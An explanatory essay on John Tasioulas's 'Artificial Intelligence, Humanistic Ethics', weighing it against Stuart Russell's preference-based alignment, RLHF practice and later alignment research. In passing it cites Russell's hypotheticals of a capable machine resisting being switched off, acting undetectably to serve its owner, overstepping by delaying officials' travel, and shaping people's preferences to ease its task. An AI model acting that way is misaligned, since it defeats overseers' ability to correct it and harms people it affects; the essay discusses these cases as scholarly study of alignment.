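# John Tasioulas's essay "Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics" (2022)

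## The essay, its author and its account of ethics

*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) is an essay by the moral and legal philosopher John Tasioulas about the place of ethics in decisions on artificial intelligence (AI). It is about ten pages long and appeared in the Spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Tasioulas argues that people who discuss AI tend to define ethics too narrowly, and that the most powerful among them treat it as a problem of maximizing the fulfilment of human preferences. He proposes instead a "humanistic" ethics, which includes matters that the arts and humanities have long studied and that science and economics handle badly.

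James Manyika edited the issue, which is titled "AI & Society". He had led the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey and joined Google in early 2022. In his introduction, *Getting AI Right* (2022), he writes that the issue has twenty-five essays and that the journal last devoted an issue to AI in 1988. The other contributors include Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose view of morality is the main target of Tasioulas's criticism.

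The essay grew out of a post that Tasioulas wrote in 2021 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. The American Philosophical Association's blog later reprinted it as *The Role of the Arts and Humanities in Thinking about Artificial Intelligence*. The post began with the claim that the course of AI depends on human choices and is not predetermined, and it ended with a plea to open the humanities to ordinary citizens. Tasioulas cut both parts from the *Daedalus* version and added passages on choices that have no single best answer and on the source of human dignity.

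### The author and the Oxford institute

Tasioulas was born in Australia in 1964 to Greek parents and trained in both philosophy and law. He wrote his Oxford doctorate, on moral relativism, under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose book *The Morality of Freedom* he cites in the essay for its account of a good life. He then taught at Glasgow, Oxford, University College London and King's College London. Most of his work before AI dealt with human rights, punishment and international law. Some of it helps to explain the essay, because he already thought that values are plural and sometimes conflict. He holds that people have human rights simply because they are human, and that these rights rest on several different human interests together with equal dignity. His theory of punishment includes mercy as well as retributive justice.

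Tasioulas was the first director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, from October 2020 to September 2025. His successor is Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher who works on ethics and the philosophy of mind. The institute initially appointed Harcourt for a twelve-month interim term, which it announced in *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*. Its *Institute team* page now lists Harcourt as director.

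The money came from Stephen A. Schwarzman, chairman and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, who gave Oxford £150 million in 2019, chiefly for a building to bring its humanities departments together. The institute belongs to the Philosophy Faculty and opened with a team of seven philosophers, according to the University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*. In the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas*, Tasioulas said the institute aims to bring the rigour and depth of the humanities to the ethical problems of AI. These problems range from whether armies should ever deploy autonomous weapons to how AI affects people's sense of their own dignity. He called philosophy the central discipline for this work, but he also thought that English-speaking philosophy has a bad habit of imitating science and needs classics,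 history and literature to correct it.

### Two questions

Tasioulas sees ethics as primarily a part of ordinary life and only secondarily an academic subject. He defines it by two questions: what it is to live a good or flourishing life, and what we owe to others, whether they are human beings, animals or even inanimate nature. An answer to the first is an account of well-being, meaning whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it. He calls what we owe to others morality, which includes their rights as well as our obligations. Philosophers construct theories about both questions, but everyone else answers them too, usually without noticing, through the choices they make.

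That is why he thinks every decision about AI involves doing ethics. He gives the example of a social robot that looks after someone who needs care. A family that buys one has judged that the safety or company it provides outweighs whatever a human carer would have given, even if no one in the family would put it that way. Legislators who write rules for the makers of such robots make a similar judgment on behalf of everybody. Even the choice to develop AI makes sense only as a way to pursue things people think are worth having, such as knowledge, health, security or control.

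This claim is modest, since it rules out standing outside ethics but does not establish which ethics is right. A utilitarian has answers to both questions too, as Tasioulas conceded in his Elson lecture at Windsor Castle, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. Its versions differ over what well-being is. Jeremy Bentham, in the eighteenth century, identified it with pleasure. Preference utilitarians identify it with getting what one prefers, where preferring an outcome just means ranking it above another. On their view, the right act is the one that most fulfils everyone's preferences, added together. So when Tasioulas attacks this doctrine, he is attacking a rival answer, and the inescapability of ethics does not favour his own answer over it.

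The essay deals mostly with narrow AI, which performs limited tasks such as recognizing faces or assessing the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or surpass the full range of human intellectual abilities. Tasioulas set it aside until his last pages because he thought it seriously doubtful that AGI would arrive in the foreseeable future, and because he thought discussing it distracts from nearer problems. He wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and a language model that drafts contracts, writes software and discusses symptoms is hard to classify as narrow AI. The two questions still apply, since someone has to decide what a more general system is for.

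### Three ways to shrink ethics

If ethics is this broad, much of what is called AI ethics is too narrow, and Tasioulas describes three ways in which people narrow it.

Tasioulas thinks many people who write about AI take too narrow a view of the content of ethics. They treat it as only a matter of fairness, by which they mean how some people fare compared with others. His examples of unfairness are face recognition systems that work less well on darker-skinned people and résumé filters that mark women down because developers trained them on records of sexist hiring. He regards these as grave wrongs. But if engineers fixed the face recognition system so that it identified everyone equally well, the complaint about fairness would be gone, and it would be even more pressing to ask whether the police should have such a system at all, given people's right to privacy. Similarly, ranking applicants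 by machine may be disrespectful to all of them, including those it ranks highly.

People also narrow the scope of ethics by treating it as a guide to personal conduct with little bearing on institutions. Tasioulas answers with Plato, who in the *Republic* studied justice in the individual soul by looking at it on the larger scale of the city. In a note, he says that effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has many followers among the technology elite, is arguably an example of this depoliticized outlook. He also considers a serious objection to his own position from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people disagree so widely about ethical truth that nobody may use beliefs about it as premises when justifying political arrangements. Tasioulas replies that the respect we owe to people who disagree with us is itself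 an ethical matter. A follower of Rawls could agree with that and still insist on keeping the more contested parts of ethics, such as theories of the good life, out of politics. Tasioulas leaves the dispute open, saying that he cannot settle it in a short essay.

Finally, Tasioulas rejects as arbitrary the assumption that ethics covers only "soft" norms, which conscience and public opinion uphold, and that law is separate. He argues that justice and personal autonomy bear directly on whether to pass a law and how to enforce it. He adds that thinkers with very different politics have defined justice as the moral rights that society and the law should in principle enforce. In his lecture, he says that someone deciding whether to buy a companion robot and a parliament deciding whether to ban AI for psychological manipulation or social ranking are both engaged in ethics.

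### Crawford's advice

Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute in New York, draws a different lesson from the state of AI ethics. In her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) she urges readers to "focus less on ethics and more on power" because, she argues, AI reliably strengthens the forms of power it serves.

There is a good case for this. Organizations have produced many sets of ethical principles. Crawford cites Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who put the number of frameworks for AI ethics in Europe at 128 in 2019 alone. Such documents come mostly from economically developed countries. AI also lacks the kind of professional governance that medicine and law have, so companies rarely face consequences for breaking their own principles. Under those conditions, refining principles takes time away from examining who owns a system, who profits from it and who gets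 hurt. People who focus on principles are also less likely to consider refusing AI in some parts of life altogether, an option Crawford wants to keep open. But when the *Guardian* asked her about the slogan, in an interview that Slashdot excerpted in *Microsoft's Kate Crawford*, she called ethics "necessary, but not sufficient".

Tasioulas points out that Crawford wants to examine power in the light of equality, justice and democracy. Equality and justice are ethical values, and anyone who defends democracy has to appeal to such values. The point is sound, because hospitals, courts and trade unions all have power, and objecting to a particular concentration of it requires a standard by which it is worse than the alternatives. Crawford's closing chapter supports his point. She wants the movements for "labor, climate, and data justice" to unite, as quoted in HASTAC's review of that chapter,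 *On Tools and Ploughshares*. In the Blog of the APA version, Tasioulas was harsher and called adopting big tech's anaemic idea of ethics a "hugely damaging capitulation".

But this answers a claim about concepts, and Crawford is mostly worried about how companies behave. She fears that they use the word "ethics" to look responsible while they avoid regulation. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*, she complained that terms like "ethics" had been "denatured" of meaning, which is very nearly what Tasioulas says himself. He accepts her worry about companies, too. In the essay he attributes the shrinking of ethics partly to technology companies that wanted to protect their commercial ambitions. In the 2023 lecture he went further and said that the industry had actively promoted the idea that ethics means self-regulation,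 by publishing codes of abstract principles and hiring in-house ethicists, to ward off stronger rules. This is plausible, but he cited no documents or cases for it in the lecture.

They disagree, then, largely about tactics, and whether to reclaim the word "ethics" or leave it to the companies. Tasioulas's broad definition gives critics a useful argument, because if legislation falls within ethics, a company cannot present its code of principles as the ethical alternative to legislation. But he told his Windsor audience that listeners are often suspicious of him because they assume that anyone who talks about AI ethics must favour self-regulation. If people already understand the word that way, a campaigner for binding law may do better with a different one. Tasioulas is right about the concept, but his definition does little to resolve the worry about companies, which can still publish a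 code while lobbying against a statute.

### Later versions and a reply

By the time of the lecture, Tasioulas had rearranged his three-part diagnosis into two deformations of ethics. The first, a "narrowing of scope", was his earlier point about enforcement, and he blamed the industry for it. The second was a "hollowing out" of content. He attributed this to AI scientists who apply the methods that work in their own field, data and optimization, to ethics, and so arrive at something like Bentham's utilitarianism. This version usefully separates self-interest from honest overconfidence, which need different remedies, but it drops the point about fairness, the most concrete of the original three.

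The 2021 post had drawn replies in the Ada Lovelace series. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, was sympathetic. Alison Powell, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, was more critical in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Otherwises, and the contribution of the arts and humanities to ethical AI* (2021). Her research network had mapped ten years of papers whose abstracts contained words such as "ethics", "moral" and "virtue", and found them in fields from bioethics and law to geography, anthropology and history. She concluded that the conversation was already far wider than the narrow one Tasioulas had described. Her evidence fairly corrects any claim about the scholarly literature as a whole, and Tasioulas offers no count of his own. It weakens his claim about powerful actors less, because a keyword in an abstract does not show which idea of ethics a company or a ministry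 acts on.

Powell also wanted to replace "procedures", one of the headings of Tasioulas's alternative, with "practices". Somebody must have had the power to set a procedure, and an institution can put a person through one without that person doing anything. Practices are what people actually do and how they make sense of their world, and they may or may not suit those in charge. This applies Crawford's question about power to Tasioulas's own proposal. Tasioulas kept "procedures" in *Daedalus* nine months later. In an updated version of the post, *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, written after June 2024, he changed the heading to "processes". He does not explain the change, and the new word still leaves open who designs the process.

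Tasioulas's alternative has three features, which he calls the three Ps. Pluralism means that there are several basic values, both in a good life and in what we owe to others, and that no single concept, such as trustworthiness or human rights, can replace them all. Attention to procedures means that how a person or machine reaches a decision matters in its own right, as does the outcome. Participation means that people live well and govern themselves by taking an active part in their own pursuits, in work and in politics, and that receiving benefits passively is no substitute.

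## Should AI serve human preferences?

Tasioulas offers the three Ps as an alternative to preference utilitarianism, which he finds especially in the work of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how people can keep control of machines more capable than they are.

### Russell's proposal

Russell begins with the worry that engineers usually build machines to pursue a fixed objective, though it is very hard to specify one that leaves nothing out. In one of his examples, a household robot has to feed hungry children, finds the refrigerator empty and cooks the cat, because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. If a weak machine goes wrong, its owner can switch it off and try again, but a very capable machine would have a reason to prevent that, since it cannot achieve its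 objective once it is off.

Russell therefore proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to fulfil human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Safety depends on the machine's uncertainty. If Robbie, the robot in Russell's stories, may be wrong about what its owner Harriet wants, it has a reason to ask her before acting. It also has a reason to let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something she does not want.

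Russell explains what he means by a preference with two imagined films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead from now on. You prefer the one you would choose. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person cares about, including other people, and machines could keep a separate model of them for each person on Earth. A machine would not adopt these preferences as its own. For example, a robot in a vegetarian home learns to cook without meat, but it will cook meat for the neighbours if they borrow it for a dinner party.

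Russell insists that nobody should install "values" in such a machine. A critic asked what gave "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists such as Russell" the right to choose them. Russell answers that installing values is exactly the mistake he wants designers to avoid, because they would probably get them wrong. In another restatement of his principles, he says that technology should respond to human values and needs "whatever they are".

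Designing AI to serve human preferences is appealing because behaviour supplies plenty of data about them, and nobody has to settle what a good life is. Russell borrows the economist John Harsanyi's principle of "preference autonomy", the idea that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. This seems tolerant when people disagree about religion, family and work. Tasioulas may be right that AI scientists are drawn to the doctrine because it suits their habits of mind, but that would not show it is false, so his case depends on his objections.

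### The arena

The first objection is that adding up preferences can override rights, which protect a person however many others would gain by ignoring them. Tasioulas asks why a few Christians shouldn't be fed to the lions if enough Romans want to watch. He gives no figures, but suppose 10 victims lose 1,000 units of preference fulfilment each, and 50,000 spectators gain 0.5 each. The victims lose 10,000 in all and the crowd gains 25,000, so the killing increases total fulfilment by 15,000. If each victim lost 5,000 units instead, the killing would still increase the total with more than 100,000 spectators, and a large enough crowd could outweigh any finite loss.

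One of Russell's two relevant replies concerns the old puzzle about killing a person and using the organs to save five others. He says a utilitarian would not consider this, because such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone. The same might hold in Rome. If a million other residents (another invented figure) each lose 0.02 units through fear of being next, the killing does 20,000 more units of harm, and the total harm exceeds the benefit by 5,000.

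But this reply depends on who is afraid. If the city only ever throws Christians to the lions, other Romans have no reason to fear. Suppose that 5,000 other Christians lose 2 units each. The added loss is then 10,000 units, and the killing still produces a net gain of 5,000. The reply gives the least protection to members of a small, despised minority, who need rights the most.

Russell's other reply is to leave malicious preferences out of the sum. He writes Alice's overall utility as her own well-being plus a number, C, times Bob's well-being. Alice is kind if C is positive and selfish if it is zero. If C is negative, she is happier when Bob is worse off, which Russell calls "negative altruism". Following Harsanyi, he thinks designers may reasonably give such preferences no weight. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he says to "zero out" these preferences, including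 pride and envy. In the book, he is warier of excluding pride and envy, because they are so common and may be essential to self-esteem.

This works against sadists, because the crowd's gain of 25,000 no longer counts and the killing is a net loss of 10,000. But some spectators may love the noise, the animals and the danger without caring whether anyone suffers, so their C is zero. Or suppose that 0.3 of each spectator's 0.5 is pleasure in suffering and 0.2 is excitement. Without the pleasure in suffering, 50,000 spectators still gain 10,000, which equals the victims' loss, so any larger crowd would make the killing a net gain.

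Excluding a preference to hurt others also needs a justification. Harsanyi argues that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another. That principle is plausible, but it concerns what people may ask of one another and does not follow from the claim that preferences determine what is good. A defender can reply that the theory always included this limit, and Tasioulas acknowledges that philosophers defend "patched-up" versions. The limit improves the theory, but accepting it concedes much of what Tasioulas wants, since something other than preferences then decides which preferences count.

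Russell seems to accept a right outright in *Human-Compatible AI*, an exchange with Nathan Gardels in the magazine *Noema*. He says that your right to life always "trumps" a religious belief that requires killing you. Taken literally, this means that no number of opposing preferences could outweigh the right. It would save the Christians however large the crowd, and Russell would no longer be simply adding up preferences.

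### Prejudice, error and adaptation

Tasioulas also objects to the preferences themselves, because many are racist or sexist, and a filter on malice will miss many of these. A patient who would rather not see a black doctor may wish the doctor no harm, but if a hospital's scheduling system honoured thousands of such preferences, black doctors would still lose patients. Russell argues that machines need not pick up the vices of the people they study, any more than criminologists become criminals. A machine that observed an official taking bribes to pay for his children's education would learn that he wants them to do well, and would look for a way to help that hurts nobody. This is a good answer when there is a decent aim behind the bad act, but there may be no such aim behind a prejudice.

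Russell is in a stronger position on misinformed preferences. His test uses films of complete lives because people often choose in ignorance. Someone who avoids durian because of its smell might love it, and a robot could have evidence of this before the person does. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played a losing move against a computer, he did not want to lose. Russell's machine is not supposed to serve preferences that depend on false beliefs, so the objection mostly does not apply to his view.

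But correcting people's preferences has its own danger. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, describes a patient who knows that a treatment would be good for them but refuses it because they fear the pain. A machine that works from preferences over whole lives might conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate them into having it. Wright, a philosopher who draws on Kant, wants machines to respect the refusal first, and then help with the fear. Russell's machine might do the same if it learned how much people care about deciding for themselves. But Wright would still disagree with how it reached that decision, because it would weigh the refusal against other considerations instead of treating it as having authority of its own.

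Sometimes it is not even clear what the error is. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. Most would rather repeat the longer trial, which contains more discomfort but ends less badly. Kahneman called this a mistake, but he also held that a theory of well-being cannot ignore what people want. Better information would not settle whether the felt experience or the remembered one counts, because that is a question about what well-being is.

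People also adapt their preferences to oppression. A woman whose family never let her study may now say she has no wish to, and a machine that serves this preference helps keep her from an education. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay in the same issue of *Daedalus*, Russell notes that culture and propaganda mold people's preferences to suit existing power structures, and that a machine might also mold preferences to make its job easier. In the book, he suggests that machines should learn which ways of changing preferences people find acceptable, such as travel, debate or time for reflection. That seems sensible for people who were free to form a view about such things, but someone who has learned not to want an education may also have learned to distrust travel and debate.

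Tasioulas concludes that in ethics we have to ask what our preferences should be. He complains that this question appears only in the last few pages of *Human Compatible*, where Russell calls for a cultural movement towards autonomy and ability and admits that it would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale". Russell comes to the topic earlier, though, in a discussion of changing preferences that opens with the Romans and their gladiators. He says machines should follow people's preferences as they change rather than fix them permanently. But a machine built on that rule in the second century would have served the Romans' preference for gladiator fights for as long as they held it.

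### A design rule or a moral theory?

According to Tasioulas, who cites page 178 of Russell's book, Russell takes it as axiomatic that the right act is whatever maximizes the fulfilment of human preferences. On that page, at least in the American edition, Russell explains why he avoids the word "values" and denies that his goal is to equip machines with ethics. He adds that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe. He also presents his principles as a guide for developers, not as laws for machines to follow. If they are only a guide, Russell is answering a narrower question, how to build a powerful machine that does not ruin us, and objections to utilitarianism as an account of right and wrong do not apply to his principles.

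This defence works as long as there is one machine and one person, but Russell himself shows why a machine cannot serve only one person. In his example, a machine called Robbie serves only Harriet. When her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting, Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane. Making Harriet legally liable would only give Robbie a reason to act undetectably. The machine therefore has to consider everyone, and the approach Russell develops, weighing people's preferences equally and maximizing the sum, is a moral principle whether a person or a machine applies it.

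He supports it with a theorem of Harsanyi's. Assume that each person's preferences are consistent enough for a number, a utility, to represent them. Assume also that an agent acting for a group is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone in the group is. Then the agent must maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not establish that the weights are equal, and Harsanyi needed a further argument for that. It also requires everyone to share the same beliefs about how the world will go. Where beliefs differ, the weights have to shift over time towards the people whose predictions come true, a result Russell helped to prove. Tasioulas objects to the theorem's second assumption because it implies that only the members' preferences matter to the group's choice, which he denies.

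Tasioulas also says that the contestability of preference utilitarianism "does not really register" in Russell's book. This is unfair, because Russell has a whole section on challenges to utilitarianism. He discusses whether anyone can compare the strength of two people's preferences, Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who enjoys everything so intensely that maximising total satisfaction would mean giving him everything, and Derek Parfit's argument that maximising the total favours a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Russell also adds his own problem, in which Harriet comes home hungry and her robot, Robbie, says it is leaving to help people in Somalia who need it more. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell allows it some loyalty to its owner.

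On rights, though, Tasioulas has a point. Most of these challenges concern how to measure and add preferences, and Russell gives the conflict with rights only a few lines, as one of several misunderstandings. He also argues that it is incoherent to object to consequentialism, the view that consequences decide what is right, because it would have undesirable consequences. But someone can object to the arena without disputing the total, because the objection is to what the crowd does to the victims.

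In *Noema*, Russell responded to Gardels, who had made a point similar to Tasioulas's pluralism, that no single conception of the good life suits everyone. Russell said that an AI that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values you describe". In his example, the AI's choice will reflect supposed communitarian values if its action affects only Chinese people, and supposed individualism if it affects only Americans. If the action affects both, whoever makes the choice will have to make trade-offs.

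Russell is right that a sum can reflect differences between people, but Tasioulas's pluralism is about the values themselves. Justice and mercy remain distinct even for one person deciding alone. Tasioulas also doubts that the options can always be ranked on a single scale, which Russell's sum requires. And although anyone making the choice must trade off Chinese preferences against American ones, that does not show that adding them up is the fair way to do it.

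### Principles that people can accept as fair

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, takes a third position. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he starts, as Rawls does, from reasonable disagreement about what is good. He argues that the main task is therefore to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. He considers several ways to find such principles, including a worldwide consensus on human rights, methods of collective choice such as voting, and Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will hold in society.

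Whether the veil rules out the arena depends on how people choose behind it. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 50,010 people involved would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of facing the lions, and would gain about 0.3 units on average. Harsanyi thought that a rational person would go by the average, which gives the same result as maximizing the sum. Rawls thought that people should not gamble with their basic liberties, and that the principles must be acceptable to whoever does worst under them. To rule out the arena, Gabriel's approach needs something like Rawls's answer, which is already a moral view about what each person is owed.

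This is roughly what Tasioulas would expect. He cites Gabriel in a note as someone who tries to extend Rawls's position to AI. His reply to Rawls, that respect for people who disagree is itself an ethical matter, also applies to Gabriel. But Gabriel, like any follower of Rawls, can accept this. He only has to commit to a small part of ethics, that people are equals and we owe them terms they can accept, and he can leave out the rest.

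Tasioulas's answer shows that Gabriel needs some ethics, but not that he needs as much as Tasioulas does. To win the argument, Tasioulas would have to show that rules for AI can also legitimately depend on contested claims about the good life. This matters for his own proposals, because some of them assume that living well means being active, and someone content to be idle could reasonably disagree. Gabriel's position has a difficulty too, since somebody has to decide which disagreements are reasonable.

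### Is preference utilitarianism the default?

Tasioulas suspects that preference utilitarianism is close to a default position among leading actors in AI. His main evidence is Russell's book. He sees the same outlook in government and business, where people use wealth as a measurable substitute for satisfied preferences. A focus on GDP then crowds out things that markets supply badly, such as access to justice. He adds that people who reject an ideology can remain in its grip. This is no doubt true, but it makes his suspicion hard to refute, and it is better to look at what researchers do.

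There is a good description of their habits up to 2024. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a "preferentist" approach dominates alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. They break it into four theses:

- Human behaviour comes close to maximizing the satisfaction of preferences.
- Rational agents, AI systems included, maximize expected utility, the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.
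- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

They call this a cluster of views rather than a unified theory. Only the last thesis comes close to preference utilitarianism, and a researcher can hold the others without it.

The cluster appears in how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers then fit a numerical reward to these choices and train the model to score highly on it. The usual formula makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the rater picks the better option. With β at 1, if a rater picks one answer over another 73 times in 100, the formula gives that answer about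 one more unit of utility, whatever the rater's reasons for choosing it.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used utility maximization and 79% did not define values. These figures support Tasioulas less strongly than they first appear to, because the sample was drawn from papers that cite four influential works, mostly about training on human feedback, a method that uses preferences and maximization by design. The readers who classified the papers also agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper assumed one basic value or several, which is the question closest to Tasioulas's complaint.

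Smart and colleagues also quote one of the four works, an OpenAI paper whose writers say their method aligns the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's own labelers and researchers. This is very different from maximizing the sum of everyone's preferences. So the evidence supports the claim that, up to 2024, many alignment researchers used preferences as their measure of what is good, usually without defending the choice. This is weaker than Tasioulas's claim, because the evidence does not show that they believed a moral theory.

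Some AI researchers have since moved away from preferences as the goal of alignment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and they want the people with a stake in the system to negotiate these norms. Their view is closer to Gabriel's than to Tasioulas's, and Gabriel is one of the many co-authors of a follow-up by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). *Full-Stack Alignment* criticizes preference models for failing to distinguish what people value from impulse, addiction and social pressure. Economists can try to "launder" preferences by removing such influences, but they then need a standard from outside the preferences to decide what to remove. Harsanyi needs such a standard too, to exclude malicious preferences.

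Edelman and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the main alternative, which is to write values down in plain language. Anthropic does this for its Claude models with a constitution. In the company's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticizes its own answers against written principles, and the results become training data. OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. In both cases, designers put values into the machine, which Russell told them not to do. Companies still train on people's ratings too, but a written constitution does not fit the description of AI as a field that only adds up preferences.

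They object that such texts rely on vague principles, which fail in new situations and then need constant patching. They propose "thick" models of value, which would record why something matters to a person, such as that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. If she asked for help with her health, an assistant might infer that she wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. They admit that the idea is still mostly theoretical.

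Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, go further and make human flourishing the target. The group includes people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They model their approach on positive psychology, which studies what makes lives go well as well as what goes wrong. They reject the idea that AI should satisfy preferences whether or not those preferences are appropriate, but they are just as worried about paternalism, so they want users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues. Some users may choose a system that helps them live up to their own long-term aims, while others may choose one that simply follows instructions.

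The question of whether to serve preferences therefore arises again for preferences about what kind of help to have, and Tasioulas's objection about oppression applies to these too. The woman who has learned to want little may well choose the assistant that follows instructions. If the designers overrule her, they are guilty of the paternalism that Laukkonen and colleagues warn against, and if they do not, the machine again helps to keep her oppressed.

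## Plural values and the case for human decision-makers

It is hard to decide whether to overrule the woman who has learned to want little, because respecting her choice and securing her an education both matter. Tasioulas thinks such conflicts are normal, since a good life and morality each involve more than one value. He lists achievement, understanding, friendship and play among the elements of a good life, and justice, fairness, charity and the common good among the elements of morality.

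He therefore rejects the idea that a single master concept, such as human rights or trustworthiness, can settle the ethics of AI. Human rights cannot do so because AI also damages the environment in ways that matter apart from their effect on people, and because some important values are not things anyone has a right to. A convict, for example, can hope for mercy but has no right to it. Trustworthiness depends on a system's respect for more basic values, so someone who asks for trustworthy AI still has to say which values those are.

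These arguments succeed against the two candidates, but many defenders of human rights only ever meant those rights as a minimum. A utilitarian can also accept both arguments and still hold that well-being is the only basic value. Tasioulas's next claim, about how values combine, is a harder challenge to utilitarianism.

### Choices with no best answer

Tasioulas denies that someone who accepts that there are many values can always rank every option by fixing how much of one value is worth how much of another. Teaching may be a better career for him than surgery, he says, but there may be no single best career, only a limited range of careers that are no worse than one another. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

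Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains a standard test for telling this apart from equality. Suppose you find neither teaching nor journalism better, and then learn that the teaching job pays £100 a year more than you thought. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would make teaching better, so if you still find neither better, they were not equal.

One weakness of the test is that you would respond the same way if one career were slightly better but you didn't know which, because £100 probably wouldn't settle the matter then either. Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, acknowledges that a minority of philosophers explain all hard choices by ignorance. He responds with Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student could foresee exactly what he would contribute to the war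 and how his mother would fare, the choice would seem just as hard. This is a good reason to think ignorance is not the whole explanation, though it relies on an intuition that the minority may not share.

### Bail and noise

Tasioulas uses incommensurability to argue against *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments. In their worst example, American asylum judges received cases at random, yet one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Judges may also be harsher after their football team loses. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend algorithms, mostly as an aid to human judgment, because a fixed algorithm always gives the same answer to the same case.

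Tasioulas objects that the book treats bail essentially as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, leaving out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. In an invented example, a judge can release a man, release him with conditions such as a curfew, or detain him. The table gives each option made-up scores out of 10 for public safety and for the effect on his dependants, and shows two ways of weighting them. Detention scores lower on safety than conditional release because the man would lose his job in jail, which makes him more likely to offend later.

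| Option | Safety | Dependants | Total (weights 0.4 and 0.6) | Total (weights 0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | 9 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Conditions | 8 | 7 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Detention | 7 | 5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Detention is a mistake on any weighting, because imposing conditions is better in both respects. Whether release is better than conditions depends on the weights. If one weighting is correct, a judge who releases the man and a colleague who imposes conditions cannot both be right. If no single weighting is correct, both decisions are acceptable, and some of what looks like noise is reasonable variation.

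The obvious reply is that like cases should be treated alike. If two men are in this position and only one gets a curfew, nobody can give him a reason for the difference. A legislature could choose one of the acceptable weightings and apply it to everyone, much as a country chooses which side of the road to drive on. Every decision would then be acceptable, and the inequality would disappear. Tasioulas acknowledges in the essay that neither consistency nor leeway for judges is guaranteed to prove better overall. In a later chapter on AI judges, he notes that intuitions differ over whether inequality between two permissible sentences is a moral defect.

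The reply seems strong for public decisions. Incommensurability means that the variation need not be an error, but the man with the curfew still has a complaint. Incommensurability also cannot excuse the asylum figures, since it is hard to believe that 5% and 88% are both reasonable rates for similar groups of applicants. The best argument for leeway is that a formula fixed in advance will miss things its designers did not think of, such as a dependant with an unusual illness.

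### Can an optimizing machine recognize a hard choice?

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimizers cannot recognize these cases. One common design adds up weighted scores, as in the table. With equal weights, release and conditions both score 7.5, which the machine treats as a tie. If the safety score for release rose from 6 to 6.1, its total would rise to 7.55 and the machine would select it. A judge who found the options incommensurable might still not consider release better after so small a change.

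The other design lists every option that no alternative beats on every criterion. It looks more promising because it would drop detention and keep the other two options, but it also keeps options that are far apart in value. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on the list, because preventing the Holocaust provides no cake. The list cannot be used to identify which choices are hard, or to distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones.

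This result applies to one type of design, and Wang says that large language models need separate treatment because they can at least generate a statement that a choice is hard. He also sketches a possible remedy using an ensemble. He is less hopeful about what happens after a machine identifies a hard choice. People often deliberate until they prefer one option. To do the same, a machine would have to revise its own objectives, and it is unclear whether anyone should want that.

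For bail, the limitation may matter less than it seems. A court could use the second design to rule out detention and leave the rest to a judge. Wang reports that researchers have done something similar for donated livers. They simulated hundreds of allocation rules, identified those that did worse on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the others. Policymakers then make the hard choice once for all patients, and a machine applies it.

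### Two arguments for human deciders

Tasioulas gives two reasons for leaving some decisions to people. The first applies where no option is best. By choosing among good but different paths, people express and develop their tastes and characters, and they would lose this form of autonomy if a machine chose for them.

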